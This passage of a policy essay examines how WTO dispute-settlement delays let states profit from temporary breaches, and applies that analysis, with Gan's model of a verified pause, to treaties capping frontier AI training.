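Brewster also found that parties appealed 40 per cent of compliance reports in the first five years of the WTO, 63 per cent in the next five and 80 per cent in the five after that. Each period had only five to ten reports, so the rise is weak evidence that governments learned to delay. When she started the count from the European request instead, parties appealed seven of ten reports in the first five years and eight of twelve in the next, so the share hardly changed. The compliance stage got longer on either count, so the evidence that proceedings slowed is better than the evidence that appeals became more frequent.

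### The sequencing problem

The DSU does not settle whether a compliance panel must come before retaliation, because the two relevant articles do not refer to each other. Article 21.5 sends disagreements about compliance to a panel. Article 22.6 requires the DSB to authorise retaliation within 30 days after the reasonable period for compliance ends, unless the respondent disputes the amount and the matter goes to arbitration.

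If a complainant applies for retaliation at once, the DSB may have to approve it before any panel has decided whether the respondent is still breaking the rules. If the complainant waits for the panel, the 30 days run out, and the respondent can argue that reverse consensus no longer applies, so it may veto the request. In the bananas dispute, the United States chose not to wait and asked for permission to retaliate in January 1999, within two weeks of Europe's deadline to comply.

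Canada proposed an amendment that year to put the compliance panel first, but more than a decade of negotiation had produced no change by the time Brewster wrote. Governments have instead made agreements case by case. The complainant usually promises to go to the compliance panel first, and the respondent promises not to object later that the 30 days have passed. These agreements protect the complainant's right to retaliate, but the complainant must wait for the whole compliance stage, including any appeal, before using it. Canada's amendment would have required the same wait, so it would have removed the uncertainty without making retaliation any faster.

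### Cotton and aircraft

The cotton dispute and the two aircraft disputes went through every stage.

| Event | Cotton (Brazil against the US) | Airbus (US against the EU) | Boeing (EU against the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for consultations | September 2002 | October 2004 | June 2005 |
| Panel established | March 2003 | July 2005 | February 2006 |
| Panel report public | September 2004 | June 2010 | March 2011 |
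| Appellate Body report | March 2005 | May 2011 | March 2012 |
| Compliance panel established | September 2006 | April 2012 | October 2012 |
| Compliance panel report | December 2007 | September 2016 | June 2017 |
| Appellate Body report on compliance | June 2008 | May 2018 | March 2019 |
| Arbitrators' decision | August 2009 | October 2019 | October 2020 |
| Retaliation authorised | November 2009 | October 2019 | October 2020 |

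In the cotton case, six and a half years passed between the appointment of the panel in May 2003 and the authorisation. Brazil won its appeal within the first two years. It asked for permission to retaliate in July 2005, days after the first deadline, but then agreed with the United States to suspend the arbitration, and the compliance panel was not in place until more than a year later. Brazil accepted some of this delay, but to avoid it, Brazil would have had to fight over sequencing. After the compliance appeal ended, the arbitration also took far longer than 60 days.

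Writing in 2011, Brewster called the aircraft cases extreme because each first panel had taken about five years. After that, the United States waited another eight years for permission to retaliate, and the Europeans another nine. In both cases, more than six years of that wait were spent deciding whether the respondent had complied, which should take a panel and an appeal about six months under the DSU.

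The Airbus and Boeing disputes were unusually large, with many subsidies to examine and an enormous record. The arbitrators eventually allowed the United States to retaliate against about $7.5 billion of trade a year and the European Union against about $4 billion. Most trade cases would be simpler, but a dispute over a secret AI programme might not be, because a panel would have to work out what the respondent had trained, and on how many chips, from evidence that the respondent mostly controlled.

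### Appeals into the void

According to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a note by Japan's trade ministry (METI), Appellate Body members' terms began to run out in June 2017, and by December 2019 only one member was left. That member's term ended a year later. Three members are needed to hear an appeal.

The United States could block Appellate Body appointments alone because the DSB makes them by ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus. American officials argue that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that, at a DSB meeting on 24 November 2026, they said they had previously identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

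Trade lawyers call an appeal to the empty Appellate Body an appeal "into the void". The DSB cannot then adopt the panel report, so the reasonable period for compliance never starts and the complainant never gets permission to retaliate. A respondent that lets the first report through can still appeal against the compliance panel's report later, but it can't appeal against the amount of retaliation the arbitrators set. The EU could get its authorisation in the Boeing case in October 2020 because the Appellate Body had ruled on compliance while it still had enough members.

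The WTO counted 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022. Governments have filed at least two more since then.

One of the two appeals came from the European Union, which has repeatedly called for the Appellate Body's return. In November 2025 it appealed against a panel report on its duties on Indonesian stainless steel. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU promised to set out its arguments in more detail "when an appeal instance becomes available", and complained that Indonesia had used the same tactic against it in a dispute over raw materials, after turning down offers of arbitration. The other appeal came from the United States, against a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

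The European appeal suggests that the problem extends beyond governments hostile to the WTO. A government that supports binding appeals in principle may still want to avoid losing a particular case. Fifty-eight members have agreed to use arbitrators as a substitute, but only in disputes among themselves.

### The reform talks

In September 2026, the United States refused for the 100th time to start filling the vacancies on the WTO Appellate Body (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). It refused for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members.

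WTO ministers agreed in June 2022 to have a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024, but they missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *Timeline* (2026), written by two long-standing observers of the WTO, shows no reported movement on any part of dispute settlement reform between December 2024 and early September 2026. Brazil's envoy became chair of the DSB in April, which seemed to improve the prospects of reviving the discussions, according to Kanth's *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (2026).

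The discussions have restarted at a very basic level. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that members agreed in September that they needed to relearn the system's history and what they had discussed after 2022. The United States objected in October to the chair's summary of members' positions. Members have held information sessions since then, including one on 27 October partly about making panel reports final. Doing so would end appeals into the void without reviving the Appellate Body, but members have only discussed the idea.

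The wider WTO reform talks may not help. The WTO (2026) lists four tracks, on decision-making, foundational issues, development and the "level playing field", and none of them covers dispute settlement. The talks are meant to produce some kind of outcome at the ministerial conference due in 2028.

Governments still bring cases. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties imposed under Section 301. The United States objected, which can delay the panel by only one meeting. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

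### State A's case on the calendar

Suppose State B discovers the illegal training run on the day it starts and requests consultations immediately. State A contests everything. The table below gives two timelines for the case, one using the longest periods the DSU allows and the other using actual averages. Both allow one month for each adoption by the DSB, and the second assumes that an arbitrator sets the reasonable period.

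| Event | Month, on treaty limits | Month, on actual averages |
|---|---|---|
| A starts the run, and B requests consultations | 0 | 0 |
| Panel established | 2 | 5 |
| Panel report | 11 | 23 |
| DSB adopts the appeal ruling | 15 | 28 |
| A's deadline to comply | 30 | 39 |
| DSB adopts the appeal ruling on compliance | 37 | 59 |
| B may retaliate | 40 | about 76 |

The last figure is the least certain because it includes about 17 months for arbitration and authorisation, based on the three large cases. If the arbitrators needed only two months, B could retaliate in about month 62. A could also shorten the case by admitting that it had not complied, though it has no obvious reason to do so. B would then skip the compliance panel and, under the treaty's time limits, get authorisation around month 33.

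The early rows matter most for a training run. Even if everyone met every deadline, the panel would not report until month 11, and A would have no obligation under a ruling until month 15. A could finish the run, use the model and train a successor before then. If each stage took its actual average time, A would have more than three years before its deadline to comply.

Both calendars also assume a working Appellate Body. Without one, A could appeal the panel report in month 11 or month 23, and B would never reach the later steps. If the two states copied the WTO's rule on appointments along with the rest of the DSU, A could disable the tribunal itself by refusing to appoint any appeal judges before it started the run.

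## What the delay is worth to a state that breaks the rules

A losing state owes nothing if it complies at the end of a case, so Brewster compares its position to holding an option to violate the rules until the litigation is over. The value of that option is easy to calculate if the breach is reversible, meaning that late compliance restores the other side's position from then on.

### The value of a temporary breach

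Suppose again that State A lets a company go on selling an AI service that has failed its safety tests, and that the sales are worth b dollars a year to A in taxes, jobs and political support. State B may retaliate from year T if the service is still on sale. A discounts future gains at a yearly rate r, so a dollar in year t is worth e^(−rt) dollars to it today. Adding up the benefit from year 0 to year T gives the value of the breach:

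V = ∫₀ᵀ b e^(−rt) dt = b(1 − e^(−rT))/r

With a benefit of $1 billion a year, a wait of four years and a discount rate of 5 per cent, V is about $3.6 billion.

The formula has no term for the size of the retaliation. If A takes the service off the market in year 4, B loses its right to retaliate before it can use it. A is then $3.6 billion better off than if it had obeyed the agreement from the start, whether B had threatened it with $10 million a year or $100 billion. The threat matters only in year 4, when A decides whether to continue. A will stop if continuing would cost it more than $1 billion a year. A conditional sanction can therefore end a breach but can't deter one. Brewster reaches the same conclusion about the WTO's formal sanctions.

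The value of the breach depends heavily on the wait:

| When B may retaliate | Value of the breach to A |
|---|---|
| After 3 years and 4 months (treaty limits) | $3.1 billion |
| After 4 years | $3.6 billion |
| After 6 years and 4 months (average durations) | $5.4 billion |
| Never, because A has appealed to an empty tribunal | $20 billion |

The last figure applies only if the benefit continues forever. All four figures are based on the assumptions that A can comply at no cost when the time comes and that it suffers no harm outside the formal procedure, such as damage to its reputation. The second assumption is more doubtful.

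### Ending a breach and deterring one

Brewster distinguishes the sanction needed to end a breach from the sanction needed to deter one, citing Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). To end a breach, a sanction must cost the state as much as it currently gains from the breach. Deterrence requires a sanction that costs as much as the state would gain over the whole life of the policy, and more if the state might escape punishment.

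In the example, B can end the breach in year 4 by threatening A with a loss of just over $1 billion a year. To deter A in year 0, B would need a penalty that A could not cancel by complying. Its present value would have to be $3.6 billion, which is about $4.4 billion if A paid it in year 4. If A thought there was only an even chance that B would discover the breach, bring a case and win, the year 4 penalty would have to double to about $8.9 billion.

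WTO retaliation may also be too small to end a breach, because it is capped at the complainant's injury. If B lost $600 million a year and its retaliation cost A the same amount, A could accept the retaliation permanently and still come out $400 million a year ahead. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment supports a treaty only if it hurts the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. They write that a punishment equal to the other party's injury may be fair, but that its fairness doesn't affect whether the treaty holds.

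Brewster writes that some scholars defend the WTO's ceiling by comparing trade agreements to commercial contracts. They argue that A should be free to commit a breach that is worth more to A than it costs B, as long as A accepts an equivalent loss. But B can't impose that loss during the first four years, so A can profit from a breach that costs B far more than it earns A, which this theory is supposed to rule out.

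Downs and colleagues also show why more ambitious agreements need stronger sanctions. In their model, two states would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty, and each is tempted to cheat on any reduction they agree to. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. A 5 per cent tariff cut needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The victim in this model can respond in the next period. If it had to wait several periods longer, as at the WTO, the cheater would gain more before the punishment began, and the states could not sustain cuts as deep.

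But deterrence may not be the right test of the WTO. Vidigal (2022), in *Remedies and Compliance*, argues that trade remedies exist to give the parties an objective basis for renegotiating their relations after a violation, and to keep uncontrolled retaliation from escalating the dispute. He observes that complainants don't sue in order to retaliate and seldom retaliate when they get permission. Instead, they use the threat to obtain compliance or a settlement. These purposes are reasonable for a tariff agreement, whose members expect to go on trading for decades, but a treaty meant to stop a state from taking a dangerous step even once would need to deter it.

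### Governments that expect to leave office

If the agreement did make A pay for past harm, with interest, at the end of the case, and B's harm equalled A's benefit, the payment would cancel the gain. A state that counted all its future costs would then have no reason to break the rules. But Brewster points out that the government that commits a breach may be out of office when the payment is due. Democracies hold regular elections, and even an autocrat who expects to rule for longer may discount costs that are several years away.

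To see how much this matters, suppose that A's government runs a constant 20 per cent yearly risk of losing office and cares about nothing that happens afterwards. If the risk accumulates continuously, as the interest does, the government has a 45 per cent chance of still being in power after four years. It discounts the benefits of the breach by both the interest rate and the risk of losing office, so it values them at

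b(1 − e^(−(r+p)T))/(r+p)

where p is the yearly risk. For a benefit of $1 billion a year, this comes to $2.53 billion.

If B's harm is also $1 billion a year, full damages with interest come to $4.43 billion in year 4. That is worth $3.63 billion today, but the government multiplies it by its 45 per cent chance of still being in office to pay.

| In today's money | A state that counts all costs | A government with a 20% yearly risk of losing office |
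|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the breach | $3.63 billion | $2.53 billion |
| Full damages, if harm equals benefit | $3.63 billion | $1.63 billion |
| Harm needed for deterrence, as a multiple of the benefit | 1.00 | 1.55 |

The government still expects to gain $0.9 billion. Full damages would deter it only if B's harm, and so the payment, were about 1.55 times as large as A's benefit. (If the government had exactly a one-in-five chance of losing office in each calendar year, the multiple would be 1.64.)

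A shorter case would solve most of this problem. With the same risk, the multiple is 1.1 if the state pays damages after one year, but 2.1 if it pays after six years and four months. Delay therefore weakens damages as well as retaliation, although damages would at least take away part of the gain.

### Three types of respondent

Brewster distinguishes respondents by what they plan to do at the end of a case.

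- **Compliance type.** This state always intended to comply before retaliation could begin. It collects the full value of the temporary breach, $3.6 billion in the example. Allowing retaliation for past harm would not affect its plan, so long as it could still cancel the retaliation by complying.
- **Noncompliant type.** This state will keep its measure whatever happens, so it can't avoid retaliation, but it benefits from postponing it. If retaliation would cost it $1 billion a year for ever, a start in year 4 instead of year 0 reduces the total from $20 billion to $16.4 billion in today's money. The delay is again worth $3.6 billion. Retaliation that covered past harm with interest would remove this saving, though the government might still prefer to leave the cost to its successor.
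- **Cost-benefit type.** This state complies if retaliation would exceed some level, such as $100 million a year. Adding past harm to the bill makes it more likely to comply in the end. It also gives the state more reason to use the free period first, because timely compliance would still wipe out the whole bill.

The high compliance rates that Taylor cites do not show how often states exploit the delay, because they count every losing respondent that eventually complies, including any that exploited the delay first.

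### Why respondents have little reason to settle

In an ordinary civil suit, a defendant who expects to lose has good reason to settle, since it will have to pay damages anyway and settling saves the cost of a trial. At the WTO, a respondent that expects to lose and then comply will owe nothing under the judgment, and if it settles early, it gives up the remaining benefit of its measure. Brewster therefore expects the injured state to compensate the violator for stopping early, the reverse of the usual settlement.

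In the example, A would want at least $3.6 billion to stop in year 0, and just under $1 billion to stop in year 3. B could offer trade concessions, or accept a compromise that left part of the measure in place. If its losses were large enough, B might gain from such a deal, but its leaders would have to explain to voters why they had rewarded another country for keeping its promises, so they may find it easier to go on litigating.

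Legal costs are too small to change the value of the delay much. Brewster cites an estimate that a complaining government can easily spend more than half a million dollars on private lawyers, and a rich respondent can use its own staff lawyers.

Once the complainant can retaliate, the state that broke the rules can end up paying for further delay. After Brazil won authorisation to retaliate in the cotton dispute, the United States agreed to provide about $147 million a year in assistance if Brazil held off its sanctions.

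Brewster thinks weak incentives to settle help explain why complainants win about 80 per cent of cases before the Appellate Body. Some scholars attribute this rate to a bias towards free trade, because they expect parties to settle clear cases and leave judges with the evenly balanced ones. Brewster replies that WTO respondents have reason to litigate even clear cases. The United States, for instance, kept defending "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties, after the Appellate Body had repeatedly ruled against it. Her explanation is plausible, but governments may also bring only their strongest cases, which would raise the win rate without deliberate delay.

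The United States went further as the respondent in China's recent case against tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act. It admitted that the tax credits were inconsistent with the relevant WTO rules, according to *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (2026), and defended them only under an exception for measures that protect public morals. The United States may have believed in that defence, but it lost and then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

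### The lawful escape clause

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards lets a government suspend some of its WTO promises and raise trade barriers when an unforeseen surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry or threatens to. Brewster compares this lawful option with breaking a rule and litigating.

| | Lawful safeguard | Breach followed by litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Serious injury, or a threat of it, from a surge in imports | None |
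| Rules affected | Limits on import barriers | Almost any WTO rule |
| Duration | Up to four years, renewable once | As long as the case lasts |
| Gradual relaxation | Required | Not required |
| When others may respond | After three years if imports rose in absolute terms, or almost immediately after a ruling that the safeguard is illegal | After the DSB authorises retaliation |

The last row shows a strange incentive not to invoke the escape clause. If a government invokes it and loses, the other side can respond within days, but if the government breaks the rules without invoking it, the other side must wait through the compliance stage and the arbitration over the amount.

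The United States raised safeguard tariffs on European wheat gluten, a protein used in baking and animal feed, and the Appellate Body upheld a ruling against it. Five days after the DSB adopted the ruling in January 2001, the European Communities imposed duties of about €13 million on American corn gluten, without needing a compliance panel or arbitration. The United States filed a complaint about the duties but dropped it when the two sides reached an agreement.

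### The American steel tariffs of 2002–2003

The same rule had much larger consequences for steel. President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs on imported steel in March 2002, initially of up to 30 per cent, and planned to keep them for three years. Bush (2003), in *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards*, later explained the decision by citing 20-year lows in steel prices and a US International Trade Commission finding that a surge of imports was causing the industry serious injury.

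The European Union requested consultations on 7 March 2002, and seven other WTO members also brought complaints. According to *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard*, a statement published by Scoop, EU governments adopted a regulation in June 2002 that would automatically impose extra duties on $2.243 billion of American exports five days after the WTO ruled against the steel tariffs. The United States therefore knew the size of the duties and what would trigger them about seventeen months before it lost the case.

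A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld its main finding on 10 November. The EU's duties were set to begin in mid-December, according to PBS (2003). On 4 December, Bush announced that the tariffs would end the next day, more than a year early.

The threat of retaliation probably explains the timing, though the administration said that economic circumstances had changed and the industry no longer needed help. Bush was also under conflicting pressures at home. Before the final ruling, *Next Move in Steel* (Hufbauer and Goodrich, 2003) observed that keeping the tariffs would please steel producers and important constituencies in West Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio, but anger the industries that buy steel.

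The threat ended the tariffs, but only after the steel industry had received about 21 months of protection, for which the United States paid nothing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*, US Trade Representative Robert Zoellick said the industry had closed 4 million tons of inefficient capacity in that time, and that companies had recorded $400 million in profits in the first 12 months, after losing nearly $5 billion in the previous 24. His figures leave out the cost to firms that had to pay more for steel, so they don't show a net gain for the country, but they do show why a government might consider a temporary breach worthwhile.

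Brewster argues that the United States could have kept the tariffs much longer if it had not called them safeguards. Based on average durations for contested cases, the EU would then have waited about four more years after the ruling. But a president cannot freely choose the legal label. American law allowed Bush to impose this kind of tariff only after the International Trade Commission had found serious injury. The quickest domestic route therefore also exposed the United States to a quick response from abroad.

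### The temporary breach puzzle

If states face no penalty for a temporary breach, we would expect them to commit one whenever it benefits them. In *Rethinking the Temporary Breach Puzzle*, Wu (2015) asks why more states don't use what he calls a "free pass", and how the WTO works as well as it does without remedies for past harm. Many governments litigate because they sincerely disagree about what the rules require, and Brewster doesn't claim that every respondent is trying to delay.

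The puzzle suggests that the formula for V leaves out real costs. To deter A, these informal costs would have to be as large as the benefit from the breach, which is $1 billion a year, or $3.6 billion in total in today's money.

#### Reputation

Other states may be less willing to make agreements with a government that breaks its promises. Brewster accepts this but argues that the damage to the government's reputation comes too late. When another state files a complaint, observers learn only that the respondent's policy is controversial, and the respondent may still win. An adverse ruling does more damage, but governments often litigate in good faith, and one that complies after losing generally keeps its standing as a trading partner. The greatest damage comes from defying a final ruling, which a respondent can avoid while still using all of the delay.

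A state might damage its reputation by deliberately dragging out cases, but other governments would need to know a good deal about a dispute to tell whether the respondent, the panel or the difficulty of the subject had caused the delay. Open defiance of a ruling is much easier to recognise. Reputation therefore adds most to the pressure on a state once the WTO's formal sanctions are already available, rather than during the years before then.

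#### Domestic politics

How much a government gains from a breach also depends on who loses from it at home. A steel tariff raises costs for carmakers and builders, who can lobby against it. Exporters add to the pressure once a foreign government publishes a list of the goods it will tax in response. These groups may make a breach unattractive even if the WTO can't.

China's restrictions on mineral exports show what can happen when this pressure is weak. Wu (2017), in *China's Export Restrictions and the Limits of WTO Law*, argues that the restrictions helped China build up strategic industries that use the minerals. Mining companies might have objected to losing foreign sales, but the state owned several of them. Complainants challenged one group of restrictions in 2009 and won on appeal in January 2012. Two months later, complainants challenged restrictions on rare earths, tungsten and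 molybdenum, and they won in August 2014. In 2016 the United States and the EU filed new cases over further raw materials. Each of the first two disputes took about two and a half years to reach a final ruling. Wu argues that the practice persisted because WTO remedies are not retrospective, which let China breach its obligations temporarily with little penalty.

#### Reciprocity and power

Injured states can also respond informally. Brewster's examples include cooler diplomatic relations, less foreign aid, slower border inspections and an unrelated trade barrier that the state never calls retaliation. When Congress was considering a tariff on goods from countries with weak climate policies, US Trade Representative Susan Schwab warned that it "could easily backfire" because other countries might impose their own versions.

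In the 2015 article, Wu explains the puzzle mainly by arguing that powerful countries have policy instruments that can impose extra costs on a trading partner tempted by a temporary breach, and that these instruments deter most such breaches. He adds that the established powers restrain themselves because they share an interest in keeping the WTO system stable.

Such pressure works best for powerful states. An American threat to restrict market access carries much more weight than the same threat from a small economy. The pressure also doesn't depend on who is legally right, so a powerful state can use it to punish a lawful policy or discourage a justified complaint. If the injured state breaks WTO rules to retaliate early, its target must also bring a case and wait for a remedy, so the remedy gap protects the unauthorised retaliation as well as the original breach.

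The self-restraint that Wu described has also weakened since 2015. In *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, Goldstein and Sykes (2025) describe an "informal exit" of the United States from the WTO under President Donald Trump and trace it to long-standing frustration with the organisation's rigid rule-making and rulings. A state that no longer values the system has less reason to pass up a profitable breach to protect it.

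#### Agreements that ask for little

Downs and colleagues argue that treaties can also appear to work well without strong enforcement because governments choose which treaties to sign, and many require little that the parties would not have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had found that states generally comply with international agreements even without the threat of punishment. They point out that a school orchestra can also make few mistakes after cutting most of its rehearsals if it switches to easier music.

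This explanation fits trade less well than some other fields, because Downs and colleagues consider the WTO an example of deeper commitments that needed stronger enforcement. But it still limits what the drafters of an AI agreement can learn from restraint in trade. A cap on training would require two rivals to give up something each might want very badly, so they would be more tempted to cheat than most governments are over a tariff.

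Downs and colleagues found a closer precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s, which limited the size of warships. They report that arms control scholars regard it as the most ambitious agreement of its kind and also the one with the most compliance problems. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

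## Whether delayed retaliation can deter a race to a decisive AI capability

An illegal tariff benefits a government every month, and its trading partners can still punish it at any time. A training run, however, may bring State A no benefit for two years and then make it too strong to punish, which changes how large retaliation has to be and how soon it has to begin.

### A prize at the end of the breach

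Suppose A's run above the cap has a probability q of producing a decisive AI capability at time W. The capability is worth V to A, and once A has it, B's sanctions no longer hurt. If the run fails, A gives up at time W and complies, which ends B's right to retaliate. Either way, B can hurt A only between time T, when it gets authorisation, and time W. Retaliation that costs A s dollars a year deters the run only if

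s(e^(−rT) − e^(−rW))/r ≥ qVe^(−rW)

The left side is the cost of the retaliation in today's money, and the right side is the expected value of the prize.

Let the prize be worth $1 trillion, with an even chance of success after two years and a discount rate of 5 per cent.

| B's retaliation begins | Yearly cost to A needed for deterrence |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $238 billion |
| After 3 months | $273 billion |
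| After 12 months | $488 billion |
| After 18 months | $988 billion |
| After 21 months | about $2 trillion |
| After 24 months or later | No amount is enough |

The annual cost B must impose is roughly the expected prize of $500 billion divided by the number of years between T and W, so halving that time doubles the retaliation B needs. Once T reaches W, B has no time left to impose any cost. Under WTO deadlines, a fully contested case would not give B the right to retaliate until about month 40.

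The amounts are also far larger than anything in WTO practice, where even the Airbus award covered about $7.5 billion of trade a year. The WTO's ceiling on retaliation would be an even bigger problem for B. Until A's run succeeds, B may not have lost any trade, so arbitrators could assess its injury at close to zero during the only months in which retaliation might work.

This breach is, however, easier to deter than a temporary one in one respect. A government that repeals an illegal tariff in year 4 keeps four years of gains, but one that abandons a training run halfway gains much less. If it expects to stop when the retaliation begins, it has little reason to start. A conditional sanction can therefore deter the run if it comes early and is large enough. If A stopped partway, it would still keep a half-trained model and whatever its engineers had learned, which might be worth having.

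The $1 trillion is an example. The cost needed for deterrence rises in proportion to the value of the prize, and leaders who thought that coming second would mean losing their country's independence might put no upper limit on that value.

### A model of a verified pause

The calculation so far assumes that State B knows about the run from the first day and can respond only with sanctions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) drops both assumptions. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to stop improving their most advanced AI while continuing safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Either could break out by secretly resuming development while the other keeps to the agreement. In the main example, the follower breaks out, so it corresponds to State A and the leader to State B.

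Although A is only six months behind, it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, about 81 per cent of A's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This contribution falls towards zero as the gap closes, so A has to finish catching up through its own, slower research.

The payoffs for each country are as follows.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other country does not respond in time | 3.2 |
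| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It goes on pausing while the other advances | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the country would then have, minus its costs. A country values its survival at 1 and full control over the future at another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both advance, while a country that advances alone and meets no response gets full control. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

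Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would have preferred that both pause.

Monitoring can reveal a breakout to B, at an average rate of m times a month. To respond effectively, B must discover the breakout within the response window, w, which Gan measures as A's catch-up time minus any delay between B's discovery and its response. B's threat to respond by restarting its own programme is credible because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. If B restarts in time, A also gets the 1.0 of an open race, but if B is too late, A gets 3.2.

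B's chance of catching A in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A complies if the 2.5 from pausing is at least as good as this gamble, which requires

m ≥ 0.383/w

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0). This is the deterrence bound. With a 12-month window, B needs about 0.032 findings a month, which gives it a 32 per cent chance of catching A in time. On average, breaking out then gains A nothing. If A tried anyway, it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and pushing that down to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring.

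Monitoring also has to cost each country no more than the agreement is worth to it. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and monitoring that produces one finding a month would cost each of them 27, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Gan calls this limit the participation bound. It equals the deterrence bound when the countries have 6.89 months to respond, which is the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter A costs more than the agreement is worth.

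The window will shrink even if both countries comply perfectly, because chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later begins with the same model but runs on more hardware.

| Months into the pause | A's catch-up time, in months | Findings per month needed to deter A | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
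| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date on which the agreement can hold. If B needs a month to restart its programme after discovering the breakout, that date falls to month 14.8, and with a two-month delay it falls to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement cannot hold even at the start. If the two countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. That is still well short of the five-year pause between the United States and China that Gan wanted to test.

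### Adding the wait for a ruling

In this model, B restarts its programme without authorisation. It could not do so under rules copied from the WTO, because the cap on training would be one of B's own obligations, and Article 23 of the DSU bars a member from suspending those without authorisation. If B resumed its training runs before a ruling, it too would be in breach. The model's delay between discovery and response should therefore include the wait for a ruling.

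There is little room for delay. At the start of the pause, A needs 12 months to catch up and B needs a window of 6.89 months, so B has about 5.1 months to spare. WTO members have taken 5.4 months on average just to get from a request for consultations to the creation of a panel.

If a panel took nine months to report, the treaty limit, B would have a window of three months. With a window that short, the agreement would be worthwhile only if monitoring cost less than half of what Gan assumes. Two months of consultations and three months of appeal would extend the wait to 14 months. A would have overtaken B two months before that, even if B had discovered the breakout on the day it began.

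The delay B can tolerate also shrinks as the pause goes on. It is only 1.7 months after 12 months of perfect compliance, and about a week after 18 months.

These figures don't include trade retaliation. The response Gan considers is resuming development, which protects B's position directly, whereas a tariff would punish A but leave B just as far behind. The damage comes from a legal ban on restarting. A treaty that let B restart at once and argue afterwards would avoid most of the delay, though it would also let B restart after making a false accusation.

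The inputs are assumptions, and changing them moves the dates considerably. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The main example fixes the leader's response window at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, and a breakout by the leader becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement ends at month 12.4. Another variant replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with those from the paper's simulation, in which racing ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. B would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable at first. The agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable.

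The model also treats A as having won once it passes B's frozen position. But in the same simulation, if B restarts only at the end of a 36-month pause, it still reaches the most advanced level of AI before A. A's temporary lead is therefore decisive only if A can use it while it lasts.

For these reasons, 5.1 months is not a sound estimate of how long a real tribunal could take. The direction of the result is more reliable. In every variant that gives the injured country any window, Gan finds that the window is shorter after two years of compliance, and any wait for permission to retaliate reduces the time left.

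### The pace of AI development in 2026

Gan's six-month gap is close to the measured gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of 14. Finke (2026) uses the seven-month figure in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end.

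The gap may be narrower now. In 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones. This is not quite a comparison of Chinese and American models, although most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. According to a newsletter article, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so these results probably make the model look somewhat better than it is.

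Near-equal rivals have less time to respond to each other. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan also gives a formula for a follower that relies entirely on its own research. Under this formula, an agreement could start only if the follower had less than half of the leader's computing power when the gap was seven months, or less than a fifth when it was four months.

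Construction is also fast. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12. A state could build a new facility of the smaller kind before its accuser had a panel. B may also need new facilities before it can resume development, and four months of building would use up most of its 5.1 months.

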